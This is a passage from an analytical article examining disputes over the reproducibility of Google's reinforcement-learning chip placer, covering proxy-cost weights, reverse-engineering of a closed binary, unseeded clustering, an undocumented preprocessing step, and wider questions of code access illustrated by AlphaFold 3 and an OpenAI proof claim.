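The 2023 study gives some idea of how much retraining for different weights can help, though it used other designs and the older Circuit Training code. The researchers ran Circuit Training and simulated annealing on two academic test designs, ibm09 and ibm15, and optimised separately for each set of weights. Changing both weights from 0.5 to 0.01 lowered Circuit Training's wirelength term by 3% on ibm09 and 10% on ibm15. On this evidence, retraining would probably have narrowed AlphaChip's gap on Ariane without closing it, but two results from other designs are a weak basis for a prediction.

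The same experiment shows that a ranking can survive a change of weights. Simulated annealing had a lower cost than Circuit Training on both designs under all three sets:

| Design and weights (density, congestion) | Circuit Training | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| ibm09 (0.5, 0.5) | 1.700 | 1.387 |
| ibm09 (1.0, 0.5) | 2.122 | 1.828 |
| ibm09 (0.01, 0.01) | 0.130 | 0.111 |
| ibm15 (0.5, 0.5) | 2.776 | 2.300 |
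| ibm15 (1.0, 0.5) | 2.819 | 2.795 |
| ibm15 (0.01, 0.01) | 0.146 | 0.136 |

The margin still varies a lot. On ibm15 it shrinks from 17% to less than 1% when the density weight rises from 0.5 to 1.0. This is a fairer test than re-scoring finished layouts, because both methods were minimising the formula used to score them. Rankings seem most likely to change with the weights when the methods make different trade-offs, as AlphaChip and the commercial placer did.

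Lower weights on crowding did not reliably produce shorter wires. With both crowding weights at 0.01, simulated annealing reduced its wirelength term on ibm09 by 13%. But when the researchers placed the standard cells, the layout needed 11% more wire than the one made with weights of 0.5, possibly because it left too little room for the cells. The effect was smaller on ibm15, and Circuit Training's layouts improved slightly on both designs.

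If a paper reports costs without their weights, readers can't tell what the training optimized or whether a competing method would have won under other reasonable weights.

### Weights depend on the scale of the terms

The re-scoring also assumes that Google calculated the three terms in 2021 as the released binary does now, which may not be true. Publishing the weights is of limited use without the exact definitions of the terms, because a weight of 0.01 on a term typically near 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.0001 on a term typically near 100.

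The *Nature* paper averages the worst 10% of congestion values, whereas the code averages the worst 5%. The average of the worst 5% is always equal or higher, so the code puts slightly more emphasis on congestion at the same weight. The San Diego team considered this discrepancy minor. The team also found that the binary halves the average density before reporting it, separately from the density weight γ. Circuit Training's default density weight of 1.0 is therefore effectively 0.5, and the recommended 0.5 is effectively 0.25.

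The congestion cost also depends on how much the program smooths congestion values across neighbouring grid cells. For one layout of Google's Ariane, TILOS recorded a congestion cost of 3.39 without smoothing and 2.66 with a smoothing setting of 2. That change lowered the layout's cost as much as cutting the congestion weight by about a fifth would have.

The *Nature* paper charts placement costs for Ariane and four blocks of Google's AI chips on an axis that stops at 0.25. Google's reference run of Ariane in the Circuit Training repository has a cost of 0.787 if both weights are 0.5 and about 0.112 if both are 0.01. The chart is therefore consistent with the stated weights of 0.01 and today's definitions of the cost terms. It is hard to reconcile with weights of 0.5 unless the terms were scaled differently, but it can't rule out other combinations of weights and definitions.

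Changing the weights can also make constants elsewhere in the program unsuitable. When the agent fails to produce a valid layout, it receives a fixed penalty as its reward. According to Cheng and colleagues, this penalty was −1 in the 2022 code and −4 in the 2025 code. With both weights at 0.01, a valid layout of Ariane gets a reward of about −0.1, which is much better than the penalty for failing. With both at 0.5, the best layout that Circuit Training found for one large design in the 2023 study had a cost of 1.253, so its reward would be −1.253, which is worse than the −1 penalty. Cheng and colleagues do not say why Google changed the penalty or whether the old value harmed training, but copying a weight without the matching penalty can be risky.

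### Does a lower proxy cost mean a better chip?

The choice of weights would matter less to chip designers if a lower proxy cost reliably led to a better chip whatever the weights were. The San Diego researchers tested this relationship twice, with both weights set to 0.5. They ran Ariane layouts produced by Circuit Training through the commercial design software and compared each layout's proxy cost with its final measurements.

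They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all pairs of layouts that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. A value of 1 means that the measures agree on every pair, 0 means that they agree on half of them, and −1 means that they disagree on every pair.

| Final measure | 2023 study (15 layouts, 45 nm) | Updated study (30 layouts, 7 nm) |
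|---|---|---|
| Area of standard cells | −0.010 | 0.058 |
| Length of wire | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |

The sizes in nanometres refer to generations of chip technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Negative slack measures how late signals arrive. The "worst" figure is the lateness of the most delayed signal, and the "total" is the combined lateness of all late signals.

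In the updated study, the correlation of 0.402 means that when two layouts were compared, the one with the lower proxy cost had less wire about 70% of the time. It used less power 66% of the time. These correlations are probably real, because two unrelated measures of 30 layouts would typically have a correlation within about 0.13 of zero. The correlations for area and timing are within that range, so the proxy cost was almost no help in predicting which of these layouts would be faster.

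The 2023 study's correlation of 0.200 between proxy cost and worst negative slack probably means that layouts with *higher* proxy costs tended to have slightly better timing. A higher proxy cost is worse, but a higher slack value is better because it is less negative. This interpretation assumes that the researchers correlated the raw negative numbers, and the measurements that TILOS published for the 15 layouts match the table only if they did. With only 15 layouts, the correlation could easily be chance.

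Lowering the proxy cost and measuring the final results is more informative than correlating the two. The San Diego team took six Circuit Training layouts and applied an optional extra step that adjusts the macros to reduce the proxy cost. The average proxy cost fell by 13%, from 0.842 to 0.735, but the final wire length fell by only 0.7%. Total negative slack improved in four layouts and got worse in two.

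Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy is "not a sound physical design strategy". Their evidence supports this conclusion for choosing between layouts that already have low costs, but it doesn't show that the proxy is useless earlier in training, when the agent has to learn to avoid terrible layouts.

### Google's replies

Goldie and colleagues responded to the 2023 study before the updated one appeared. They argue that machine-learning proxies often correlate only weakly with the real goal. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word even though their developers want them to be useful in other ways. Goldie and colleagues also point out that the correlations for the overall cost were positive except for area, which Google treats as a fixed limit and doesn't try to minimise. The timing figures support this only weakly because of the sign problem described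 above.

The comparison with language models is only partly convincing. A noisy signal can be good enough for training if there are many examples. But a chip designer has to choose one layout, and a proxy that is nearly unrelated to timing doesn't help with that choice. Google can avoid this problem by running several candidates through the commercial software, as long as the agent produces some good ones.

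Goldie and colleagues also object that the study included only layouts with costs below 0.9, which excluded most of its own main results. This criticism is reasonable because restricting the range of one measure usually weakens its correlation with another. Height, for example, would predict basketball ability less well among professional players than among the general public. The updated study raised the limit to 1.0, but that still left a narrow range of good layouts.

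However, comparisons across a wider range don't clearly support the proxy. On BlackParrot, a larger processor design at 45 nm, the human expert's layout had a proxy cost of 1.263 and AlphaChip's had 0.970. The human layout was still better on all five final measures and used 22% less wire. This is a single design, but the worse layout had a much lower proxy cost.

Goldie and colleagues' other main objection is to the weights themselves. Newer chips often need several manufacturing steps to print a single layer, so congestion becomes a problem at lower densities than on older chips. Google developed its method for chips at 7 nm and below, and Goldie and colleagues say the density and congestion weights should probably be adjusted for 45 nm. They add that Google engineers raised this before the 2023 study came out and that its authors did not act on it.

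Both sides can cite advice from Google engineers. The San Diego researchers used the weights that the engineers gave them for internal runs, but they don't appear to have retuned those weights for the older technology. Goldie and colleagues do not suggest specific values.

The updated study weakens this objection but does not fully answer it. Moving to a 7 nm academic technology improved the correlations with wirelength and power, as expected if Google's argument is right, but the correlation with timing remained negligible. It is also unclear whether different weights would help much, because none of the three terms alone had a correlation above 0.15 with either timing measure, and reweighting three weak predictors usually produces another weak one. Settling this would require training the agent with several sets of weights at 7 nm and measuring the final chips each time. Mirhoseini and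 colleagues did something close to this for one block in their ablation and found that the congestion weight affected both timing and wirelength.

Adding congestion to the cost in proportion to its size may also be a problem. Congestion does most of its damage when the wires no longer fit, and reducing it below that point may achieve little. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's layouts had lower proxy congestion than the human experts' on two large 7 nm designs, yet the commercial software wired both sets of layouts with either no manufacturing-rule violations or very similar numbers of them. A high congestion weight could therefore have made AlphaChip accept longer wires in exchange for a reduction in congestion that the finished chip didn't need.

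Goldie and colleagues also cite AutoDMP, a placer from the chip company Nvidia, as evidence for the proxy. Its developers used similar wirelength, density and congestion costs and found that these did correlate with final measures. This suggests that the three ingredients are sensible, but it is less informative about Google's particular definitions and weights. *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement* criticises reinforcement-learning placers in general for tending to optimise "oversimplified proxy objectives", and it proposes refining layouts with timing results from later design stages.

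### A contest with published weights

In 2026 the companies Hudson River Trading and Partcl ran a macro-placement contest that used the same formula, with both weights publicly fixed at 0.5. The winners' account shows that the weights strongly influenced their work.

In *How team Archgen Ranked First*, Naveen Venkat reports that a late version of the team's program averaged about 0.076 for wirelength, 0.519 for density and 1.252 for congestion across 17 designs. Wirelength was only 8% of the total cost, so the team concentrated on reducing congestion. If the organisers had set the density and congestion weights to 0.01, wirelength would have made up 81% of the cost of the same layouts, and the sensible strategy would have been very different.

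The team also searched with weights that differed from the official ones. At one stage, its program ranked possible changes using a density weight of 1 and a congestion weight of 2.5, then kept a change only if it improved the official score. This is legitimate and can help a search escape a dead end, but a full description of such a system must include both the search weights and the weights for the final score.

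Under the rules in Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026*, the seven entries with the lowest proxy costs go through a full chip-design process, and the $20,000 grand prize depends on their timing and area. A layout like the human expert's for BlackParrot, which had good final measurements but a high proxy cost, might never reach that stage.

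## What can outsiders check when part of a system is closed?

The exact definition of the proxy cost in the 2026 placement contest is public. Venkat refers readers to the contest's setup file and to documentation from the TILOS project, whose researchers had reconstructed a Google program without seeing its source code. They could do this because Google let outsiders run the program. Other developers allow less access, and what outsiders can check depends on the access they get.

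| What outsiders get | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full source code | The San Diego team's simulated annealing program | Read it, rerun it and change one part at a time |
| A binary | Google's plc_client | Run it on any input and compare outputs |
| Access through a server | AlphaFold 3 when its paper came out | Submit the inputs that the operator allows, up to a limit |
| Outputs only | OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof | Check the outputs themselves |
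| Nothing but a report | Google's private test against commercial placers | Check that the reported numbers are consistent |

With full source code, outsiders can also remove causes of variation. Simulated annealing calculates exponentials, and different processors may round them differently. Cheng and colleagues replaced that calculation with a stored table of values and packaged their program with its software environment. Each of its 80 parallel searches then gave exactly the same layout on every Intel and AMD processor they tried.

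Open code doesn't guarantee that outsiders can reproduce a result. Google's learning code is open, but Cheng and colleagues saw one training run succeed and another fail on the same machine with the same input and seed. They have not found the cause.

### Reconstructing a binary from its outputs

Circuit Training calls Google's binary through an interface called plc_client. The binary uses force-directed placement to position the clusters of standard cells after the agent has placed the macros, and it calculates the proxy cost. Anyone can give the binary a layout and get a cost back, but outsiders can't see how it calculates that cost.

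The San Diego team wrote its own version of the cost calculation, ran both programs on the same layouts and compared the results. It had wirelength and density by 17 August 2022 and congestion by 25 August. Congestion was probably hardest because it involves so many separate rules, which *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* sets out:

- If all of a wire's connection points lie in one grid cell, the program ignores the wire.
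- If they lie in two cells, it draws an L-shaped route between them.
- If they lie in three, the route depends on how the cells are arranged.
- If they lie in four or more, it draws a separate two-cell route from the source to each of the others.

The program then smooths the wiring totals over neighbouring cells and adds the routing space that the macros take up.

The final match was very close. TILOS published these values for Google's own version of Ariane:

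| Cost term | Google's binary | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.0501866200 | 0.0501866201 |
| Density | 0.7500626080 | 0.7500626224 |
| Congestion, without smoothing | 3.3857298932 | 3.3857299314 |

The largest difference across the ten comparisons TILOS published in those two entries was about 3 parts in 100 million, small enough to come from rounding.

The team achieved this using outputs and help from Google engineers, who answered questions in meetings and in a shared document. The engineers explained, for example, that Google's input format merges multiple outputs of a cell. Mustafa Yazgan, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, reviewed the congestion rules with the team. Goldie and colleagues deny that Google engineers confirmed that the 2023 study was correct, but they do not discuss Yazgan's review. A team without such help might have needed much longer or settled for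 a worse match.

Force-directed placement is harder to verify because it has many steps. All the clusters start at the centre of the chip. In each round, the program scales the pulls and pushes between components to limit how far a cluster can move, and it cancels any move that would push a cluster off the chip. A small difference in an early round can therefore affect all later rounds. The 2023 study describes this procedure but gives no agreement figures, and refers readers to a comparison on Ariane in the project's repository.

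### What matching can miss

All ten published comparisons used versions of Ariane, whose 133 macros are all the same size, so they might not have revealed a mistake in handling mixed sizes. The other large designs in the San Diego studies have macros of several sizes.

Averages can also hide errors. Google's Ariane has a grid of 35 by 33 cells and 2,310 congestion values, two per cell. The congestion cost averages only the worst 5% of these values, or about 115. If the reconstruction got a less crowded cell slightly wrong, the cost would not change. The error would appear only in a layout where that cell was among the worst.

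TILOS's *Plc client*, the documentation for the reconstructed program, describes the program's functions as "almost the same" as Google's. The program does not handle every unusual case, because its developers considered some unlikely to occur while the agent places macros. Leaving those cases out is reasonable for studying the agent but may be less safe for other placement methods, which can produce different kinds of layout.

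Optimisation makes small errors more serious, because a search program that tries millions of layouts will tend to find any that the reconstruction scores too favourably. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by using their own code during simulated annealing and Google's binary to score the final layouts. A mistake in the reconstruction could have misdirected their search, but it could not have made the final scores look better than they were. If anything, it would have put simulated annealing at a disadvantage against Google's method.

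Even a perfect match would only show how the released binary behaves, not which rules Google used for the *Nature* experiments.

A binary can also change without outsiders knowing how. Between the two San Diego studies, Google updated Circuit Training's open code and its binary. Cheng and colleagues could read the open code and list what had changed, such as a drop in training episodes per iteration from 1,024 to 256. For the binary, they could report only that the version had gone from 0.0.3 to 0.0.4 and that they had installed newer software libraries with it. Rerunning the 2022 comparisons on version 0.0.4 would show whether those ten values had changed, but it could miss changes in untested cases.

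### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues call the reverse-engineering unnecessary. They say that anyone can read, run and modify every line of the reinforcement-learning method, and that Google provides source code or binaries for all the steps before and after it. They say the two hidden functions are binaries for speed. Google keeps the old force-directed placer only so that others can exactly reproduce the published method, and now recommends a newer one, DREAMPlace, which gives better results.

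This is a good answer for someone who only wants to rerun the method, because the binary works and a rewrite might introduce errors, as Goldie and colleagues warn. It is less convincing for someone who wants to understand the method, because a developer can compile a program for speed and still publish the source code. The cost function is central to the method, and outsiders would not have known about the halved density term or the 5% congestion average without the reconstruction.

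DREAMPlace doesn't solve this problem. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out because they wanted to test the 2021 method, not a later version that combines it with a placer already known to work well.

### A second binary with no seed

Circuit Training also depends on hMETIS, an academic program from the 1990s that Google did not write. hMETIS divides the standard cells into clusters in a way meant to cut as few connections as possible. It makes random choices, and the binary has no setting for the random seed, so two runs on the same chip design can produce different clusters. The agent then gets a slightly different problem.

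TILOS saw this kind of variation in August 2022. A Google engineer clustered the team's version of Ariane with Google's internal tools and got 736 clusters, while the San Diego team used the released code and got 738. The wirelength costs differed by about 0.5% and the congestion costs by 0.1%. These gaps are small but far larger than the differences between the two cost calculators. Randomness in hMETIS or a difference between Google's internal code and the released code could explain them. Without a seed, a single comparison can't separate the two explanations.

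In separate documentation, TILOS reports that its rewritten code exactly matches Circuit Training's results for dividing the chip into a grid, grouping related cells and clustering them. That is plausible for the first two steps, which follow fixed rules. The clustering results would presumably match exactly only if both programs started from the same hMETIS output.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't regenerate the clustered inputs of their 2023 study. Anyone with a saved copy of those inputs can still start from them, but nobody can repeat the step that produced them.

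hMETIS also comes as a compiled library that accepts a seed. For later work, the team wrote a C++ wrapper that passes the user's seed to this library. The same seed now gives the same clusters every time, although hMETIS itself is still closed.

The team then used the wrapper to measure how much the clustering matters. It clustered a 7 nm version of Ariane with five different seeds, which gave between 782 and 791 clusters, and ran simulated annealing on each result. The proxy costs were all between 0.917 and 0.937. After the full design process, the slowest signal was 95 to 104 picoseconds late in four of the layouts and 398 picoseconds late, or 44% of the clock period, in the fifth. The fifth layout's proxy cost was only about 2% higher than the others'.

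One bad result in five might be a fluke of the design software. Across 30 runs combining the five clusterings with six annealing seeds, the average was 117 picoseconds. Still, if two methods are each tested on one chip with one random clustering, the difference in timing may be partly luck.

### AlphaFold 3 on a server

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Researchers could already download the code and weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2. This time they got a web server for non-commercial use and pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run.

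Outsiders can test a server's accuracy well by comparing its new predictions with structures that laboratories determined after the model's training. They can't remove a component to see what it contributes, and they have to trust the operator not to change the model during the test. AlphaFold 3's server also limited users to ten predictions a day, so one user would have needed 40 days to test 400 structures.

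The server also restricted which small molecules users could submit. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to the journal, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) objected that this made it impossible to test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had asked repeatedly for the code while reviewing the paper for *Nature* and did not get it.

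In their letter, which more than 1,050 scientists endorsed, Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They also doubted that anyone could fully validate such a program with so little access to the original. The San Diego team, by comparison, could run Google's binary on its own layouts without a daily limit.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the journal in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), saying that it encourages openness but accepts that authors sometimes can't share code. She said its editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and ask for alternatives when code can't be shared, such as pseudocode that reviewers can see. She did not say which factor had decided this case.

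*Nature* followed with an unsigned editorial on 22 May, arguing that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies promotes the sharing and verification of knowledge. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* quotes this argument and replies that it is unclear how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so. Wankowicz and colleagues added that the policy lets the journal apply different standards to different organisations without explaining its decisions to readers.

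The protest seems to have worked quickly. Wankowicz and colleagues had collected more than 500 signatures when the developers announced that they would release the model for academic use within six months. The developers released the code on 11 November 2024, about six months after the paper. The licence still restricts who can check the results. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes *Nature*'s news report, anyone could use the code non-commercially, but only academic scientists could request the weights. Goddard (2024) reported in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two to three days.

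An academic could now run the actual model on hundreds of structures and change parts of the code. A scientist at a drug company could read the code but not run it with DeepMind's weights.

Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Ouyang's *Democratizing science Boltz 1* describes an equivalent model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released later in 2024, with open code and permission for commercial use. A group at Columbia University and the OpenFold Consortium later released a preview of OpenFold3. Drug Discovery Online (2025) quotes its developers as aiming for a "bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3. Two programs with the same weights could in principle match that closely, but a newly trained model would have different weights and make somewhat different predictions.

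Outsiders can use these projects, and their existence suggests that the paper described the method well enough for experts to build similar systems. But the projects can't confirm AlphaFold 3's published scores. If a reimplementation scores lower, its developers may have made a mistake or trained it differently, or the paper may have left something out. Only tests of the original model can separate these possibilities.

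### Checking outputs without the system

Some results can be checked without access to the system that produced them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians can check each step of the proof in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the theorem is no less certain because the model is closed.

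Outsiders can't use the proof to confirm what OpenAI said about how the proof was found. According to *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026), the company said its researchers had worked with around 10,000 AI agents for just under 90 hours. A correct proof would look the same if the work had taken a month or if people had supplied the main idea.

The origin of the ideas was also in dispute. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on a related problem using several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's approach sounded suspiciously familiar. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was published, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Outsiders would need training records to investigate further,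 because the proof cannot show where the ideas came from.

Unlike a proof, an average success rate depends on the failures as well as the successes. Suppose a company publishes 50 correct solutions to hard problems. The success rate would be 50% if its model attempted 100 problems and 5% if it attempted 1,000, but the published solutions could be the same in both cases.

If a company publishes its model's answer to every problem, outsiders can recalculate the score, but they still need to know how many attempts the model made. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A company that kept only the best attempt at each problem could report a score of around 95% for a model that usually fails. To rule this out, outsiders need either complete logs that they trust or the chance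 to run the model themselves on new problems.

Anyone with a chip's layout, its design and the right software can measure the layout's wire length and timing without the program that placed the macros. Google has not published the layouts of its own AI chips, so outsiders can't measure those.

Outsiders have only Google's account of one of its comparisons. Goldie and colleagues report that in May 2020 Google compared its method with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 blocks of its AI chips. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had made them. Google's method beat one commercial product by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Blind ranking is a good way to reduce bias, and the result is some evidence for the method, but readers can check little more than that each set of numbers adds up to 20. Nobody outside Google can examine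 the layouts, the products' settings or the choice of blocks.

### How good are the reasons for withholding?

Goldie and colleagues say that they can't publish the comparison because standard licences for commercial design software forbid it. If so, they have a good reason for not naming the products, and the restriction comes from the vendors, not Google. But readers have no more evidence than if Google had chosen to keep the details secret.

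Licence terms can change. Major vendors began allowing researchers to share the scripts that control their software after discussions with the San Diego team. Cadence let the team publish its scripts, and Cheng and colleagues say that people with licences for the two Cadence programs can now fully replicate their results.

Not all of the San Diego work is open either. The team reports its 12 nm results only as ratios to protect the intellectual property of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Goldie and colleagues object that this prevents direct comparison even by someone with access to the technology. They also say they asked more than ten times for the processed chip designs behind the 2023 study's 45 nm results and did not receive them. Cheng and colleagues say all the test cases for the updated study are public.

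Export rules restrict what technology a company can send abroad, and they may be a good reason to delay a release. Goldie and colleagues say that Google checked its compliance with these rules before releasing Circuit Training. The preparation, which also included removing the code's dependence on Google's internal systems, took more than a year. The rules did not prevent Google from releasing the learning code. Goldie and colleagues give speed, not export control, as the reason for supplying the cost function as a binary.

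DeepMind closed AlphaFold 3 at least partly to protect trade secrets. It initially said that a server struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests, and Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions, but argue that a paper that discloses so little belongs on a company website and should not carry the authority of a scientific journal.

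Partial publication is probably better for science than complete secrecy. AlphaFold 3's pseudocode, for example, gave other groups a useful start. But a commercial reason for withholding code does not make the published scores more reliable, and it is a weak reason to refuse reviewers access, since they could read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

Safety could justify much stricter limits, because a company can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Google DeepMind addressed the risks in a separate document, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). People still disagree about how large these risks are. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) describes a concern that AI could help even inexperienced people misuse biological data. It also notes that turning a digital design into a working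 protein remains the largest barrier. Many researchers, it adds, expect biological AI tools to do more good than harm by speeding up work on diagnostics and treatments.

Safety can't easily explain why AlphaFold 3's code was unavailable in May but free to download in November, unless the developers used those months to assess the risk. It better explains why people must apply for the weights, because an application lets the company see who they are. A ban on commercial use mostly protects the company's business, since a drug company is not obviously more likely than a university to build a weapon.

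## What happens when a methods section leaves out a step?

An omitted step is harder to notice than withheld code because the methods section can look complete without it. Readers may notice the gap only when they see the code or fail to match the result. The step could account for all of the headline result or none of it. To find out, someone has to run the system with and without the step, enough times to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. Google's chip-placement system is a useful example because Google and its critics have both tested the effect of the same omitted step, with results that at first seem to conflict.

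### Starting positions in Google's chip placer

Mirhoseini and colleagues report in *Nature* that they used hMETIS to group millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The agent then starts with an empty chip and an "unplaced netlist" (a netlist lists a chip's components and their connections). They mention that commercial software produced the netlist and had been given the block's size and the locations of its external connections. They don't mention that the software also gave every component a provisional position, or that the clustering used those positions.

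The San Diego researchers learned about this in 2022. Google showed one of them, Andrew Kahng, a script at a meeting on 19 May and released the clustering code on 10 June. In its log, TILOS calls the use of positions "very unexpected". Kahng had peer-reviewed the *Nature* paper, and the step had not been apparent during the review. In *For the Record*, a public statement that year, he wrote that the paper and the repository did not contain enough to implement the whole method because key preprocessing steps were missing. He added that Google was working to fill the gap.

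TILOS considers the clustering one of the most crucial undocumented parts of Circuit Training. Its documentation describes the process in the released code:

1. hMETIS divides the cells into more than 500 clusters, using only their connections.
2. The code splits any cluster that spans too great a distance. The limit is √(width × height / 16), which is a quarter of the side length on a square block.
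3. The code merges very small clusters with their nearest neighbours if these are within half that distance. A cluster counts as very small if it has no more than about a quarter of the average number of components.

The code needs rough cell positions to do the splitting and merging, so it requires a provisional layout of the whole block, including the macros. This is awkward for a paper about placing macros automatically, because another program has already placed them once, and some information from that layout could reach the agent through the choice of clusters. However, Goldie and colleagues say that the agent has no access to the provisional positions themselves. The *Nature* paper says that the baseline methods received the same clusters, so any benefit may not have been limited to Google's method.

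### Did the positions improve the layouts?

For the 2023 study, the San Diego researchers kept the splitting and merging but replaced the real starting positions with useless ones. They put every component of a 45 nm version of Ariane at a single point, trying one point near the middle of the chip and two in opposite corners. The finished layout needed 4,295,572 micrometres of wire with the real positions and between 4,606,716 and 4,738,717 with the useless ones, an increase of 7% to 10%. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* concludes that starting positions from commercial software are "an important element" of Circuit Training.

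This result became part of a broader case against the *Nature* paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, wrote in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google had withheld a critical detail, a step that "improved key metrics by 7–10%". The 2023 study gives that range for wire length alone. In the log, power and standard-cell area stayed within 1% of their original values. The spare time on the slowest signal fell by about a third to a half, from 0.336 nanoseconds to between 0.171 and 0.228, but this measure varies a lot between runs. It was 0.193 when Google engineers trained on clusters made from real positions.

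Goldie and colleagues call the test contrived. If every component is at the same point, no cluster spans any distance, so the code has nothing to split. Every cluster is also next to every other, so the code has no sensible way to choose which ones to merge. This is a good objection because the test measures the harm from false positions, and the benefit of real ones could be much smaller.

Goldie and colleagues are less fair when they say the critics thought the agent itself used the positions. According to the 2023 study, the steps that prepare the agent's input use them.

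The San Diego team had already run a better test in September 2022. It set hMETIS to produce the same number of clusters as before and skipped the splitting and merging. The layout needed 4,304,113 micrometres of wire, only 0.2% more than with real positions. The team noted the contrast with the dummy positions in the log. But the 2023 paper's discussion of starting positions covers only the dummy runs, although it refers readers to the log for further results. Anyone who read only the paper would probably have overestimated how much the starting positions helped.

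Google ran a similar test on one block of its TPU v6, a later AI chip. It skipped the splitting and merging and changed an hMETIS setting from 5 to 1, which makes hMETIS itself produce more even clusters. Wire length was 5,176 with the provisional positions and 5,133 without them, in units that Goldie and colleagues do not give. Total negative slack was about 5% worse without them, and congestion was the same. Because Google also changed the hMETIS setting, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the omitted step. Still, Google got a similar layout on this block without the provisional positions.

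In the updated study, Cheng and colleagues repeated both kinds of test with newer code, a 7 nm version of Ariane and twice as much training. They again tried three sets of dummy positions, and did a fourth run with no positions and the splitting turned off. All four layouts needed less wire than the one made with real positions.

| Test | Change | Wire with real positions | Wire without them | Difference |
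|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2022, 45 nm | Dummy positions | 4,295,572 | 4,606,716 to 4,738,717 | 7.2% to 10.3% more |
| San Diego, 2022, 45 nm | No positions | 4,295,572 | 4,304,113 | 0.2% more |
| Google, 2024, TPU v6 block | No positions | 5,176 | 5,133 | 0.8% less |
| San Diego, 2025, 7 nm | Dummy positions | 1,026,239 | 951,872 to 992,912 | 3.2% to 7.2% less |
| San Diego, 2025, 7 nm | No positions | 1,026,239 | 975,230 | 5.0% less |

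### How much of the difference is chance?

Each San Diego figure in the table comes from a single run, and Google reports no repeats. This is a serious weakness because Circuit Training's results vary a lot between runs. In October 2022, TILOS reported six runs of the older code on the 45 nm design with identical settings, though with a faster clock than in the tests above. Wire length ranged from 4,654,146 to 5,059,042 micrometres, a spread of almost 9%, with a standard deviation of 2.8%.

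With that much variation, chance would not often produce gaps as large as those in the 2022 dummy tests. But all three gaps depend on the same reference run, so if that run was lucky, all three are too large. Two other results give some reason to suspect that it was. When Google engineers trained on the team's clusters, their layout needed 1.9% more wire than the reference run's. Another San Diego run used real positions from a slightly different procedure, in which the commercial synthesis program placed both the macros and the cells. That layout needed 4,590,581 micrometres of wire, almost as much as the best of the dummy runs.

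The reference run in the updated study may have been unlucky. Cheng and colleagues also report nine runs of the same design to measure variation, and these averaged 1,007,760 micrometres of wire. Compared with that average, the layouts without real positions used 1% to 6% less wire. One run of each alternative is not enough to show that real positions do harm, but there is no sign that they help.

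The updated study also complicates Google's explanation of the 2022 result. If dummy positions ruin the clusters, they should have made the 7 nm layouts worse too, but they didn't. The older code, the shorter training or the 45 nm design might have made bad clusters more harmful in 2022, or the gap that year might have been partly luck.

The three most relevant tests used no positions, and none showed a meaningful loss. The omission therefore probably had little effect on the quality of Google's layouts. This is tentative because nobody has published a test with the experimental system on the blocks in the *Nature* paper. Uneven clusters might matter more in those blocks, which have millions of standard cells, compared with about 100,000 in Ariane. More runs would also help. With a standard deviation of 2.8%, researchers would need about 14 runs with the step and 14 without it to have a good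 chance of detecting a 3% difference.

The step also appears in some versions of the system and not in others. Google used the step for the *Nature* experiments but left it out of the paper. The released code included it from June 2022 and still did in the February 2025 version that Cheng and colleagues tested. Goldie and colleagues say that Google has removed it from its production system because it is unnecessary.

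### Two mismatches without a measured effect

The information the agent receives about which components belong together also differs between the paper and the released code. This information is an adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of macros or clusters is connected.

In the paper, the strength of the connection between two components depends on the number of registers between them, called the register distance. Registers are small storage elements that hold a signal until the next tick of the clock. The strength is 1 at distance 0 and halves with each extra register, and there is no connection beyond distance 4. The released code counts only direct connections. Suppose a signal passes through two registers on its way from one memory array to another. The paper's matrix links the two arrays with a strength of 0.25, while the code's matrix has no link between them, although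 the agent might still infer one through the clusters that contain the registers.

Cheng and colleagues note that register distance is a well-known technique and makes sense if timing is important. An agent without it might be worse at keeping related macros together, but they did not test this. The effect may have been small, though the evidence is indirect. Google says its second team replicated the *Nature* results with its own implementation before releasing it. If that implementation already used direct connections, the agent was able to do well without register distance.

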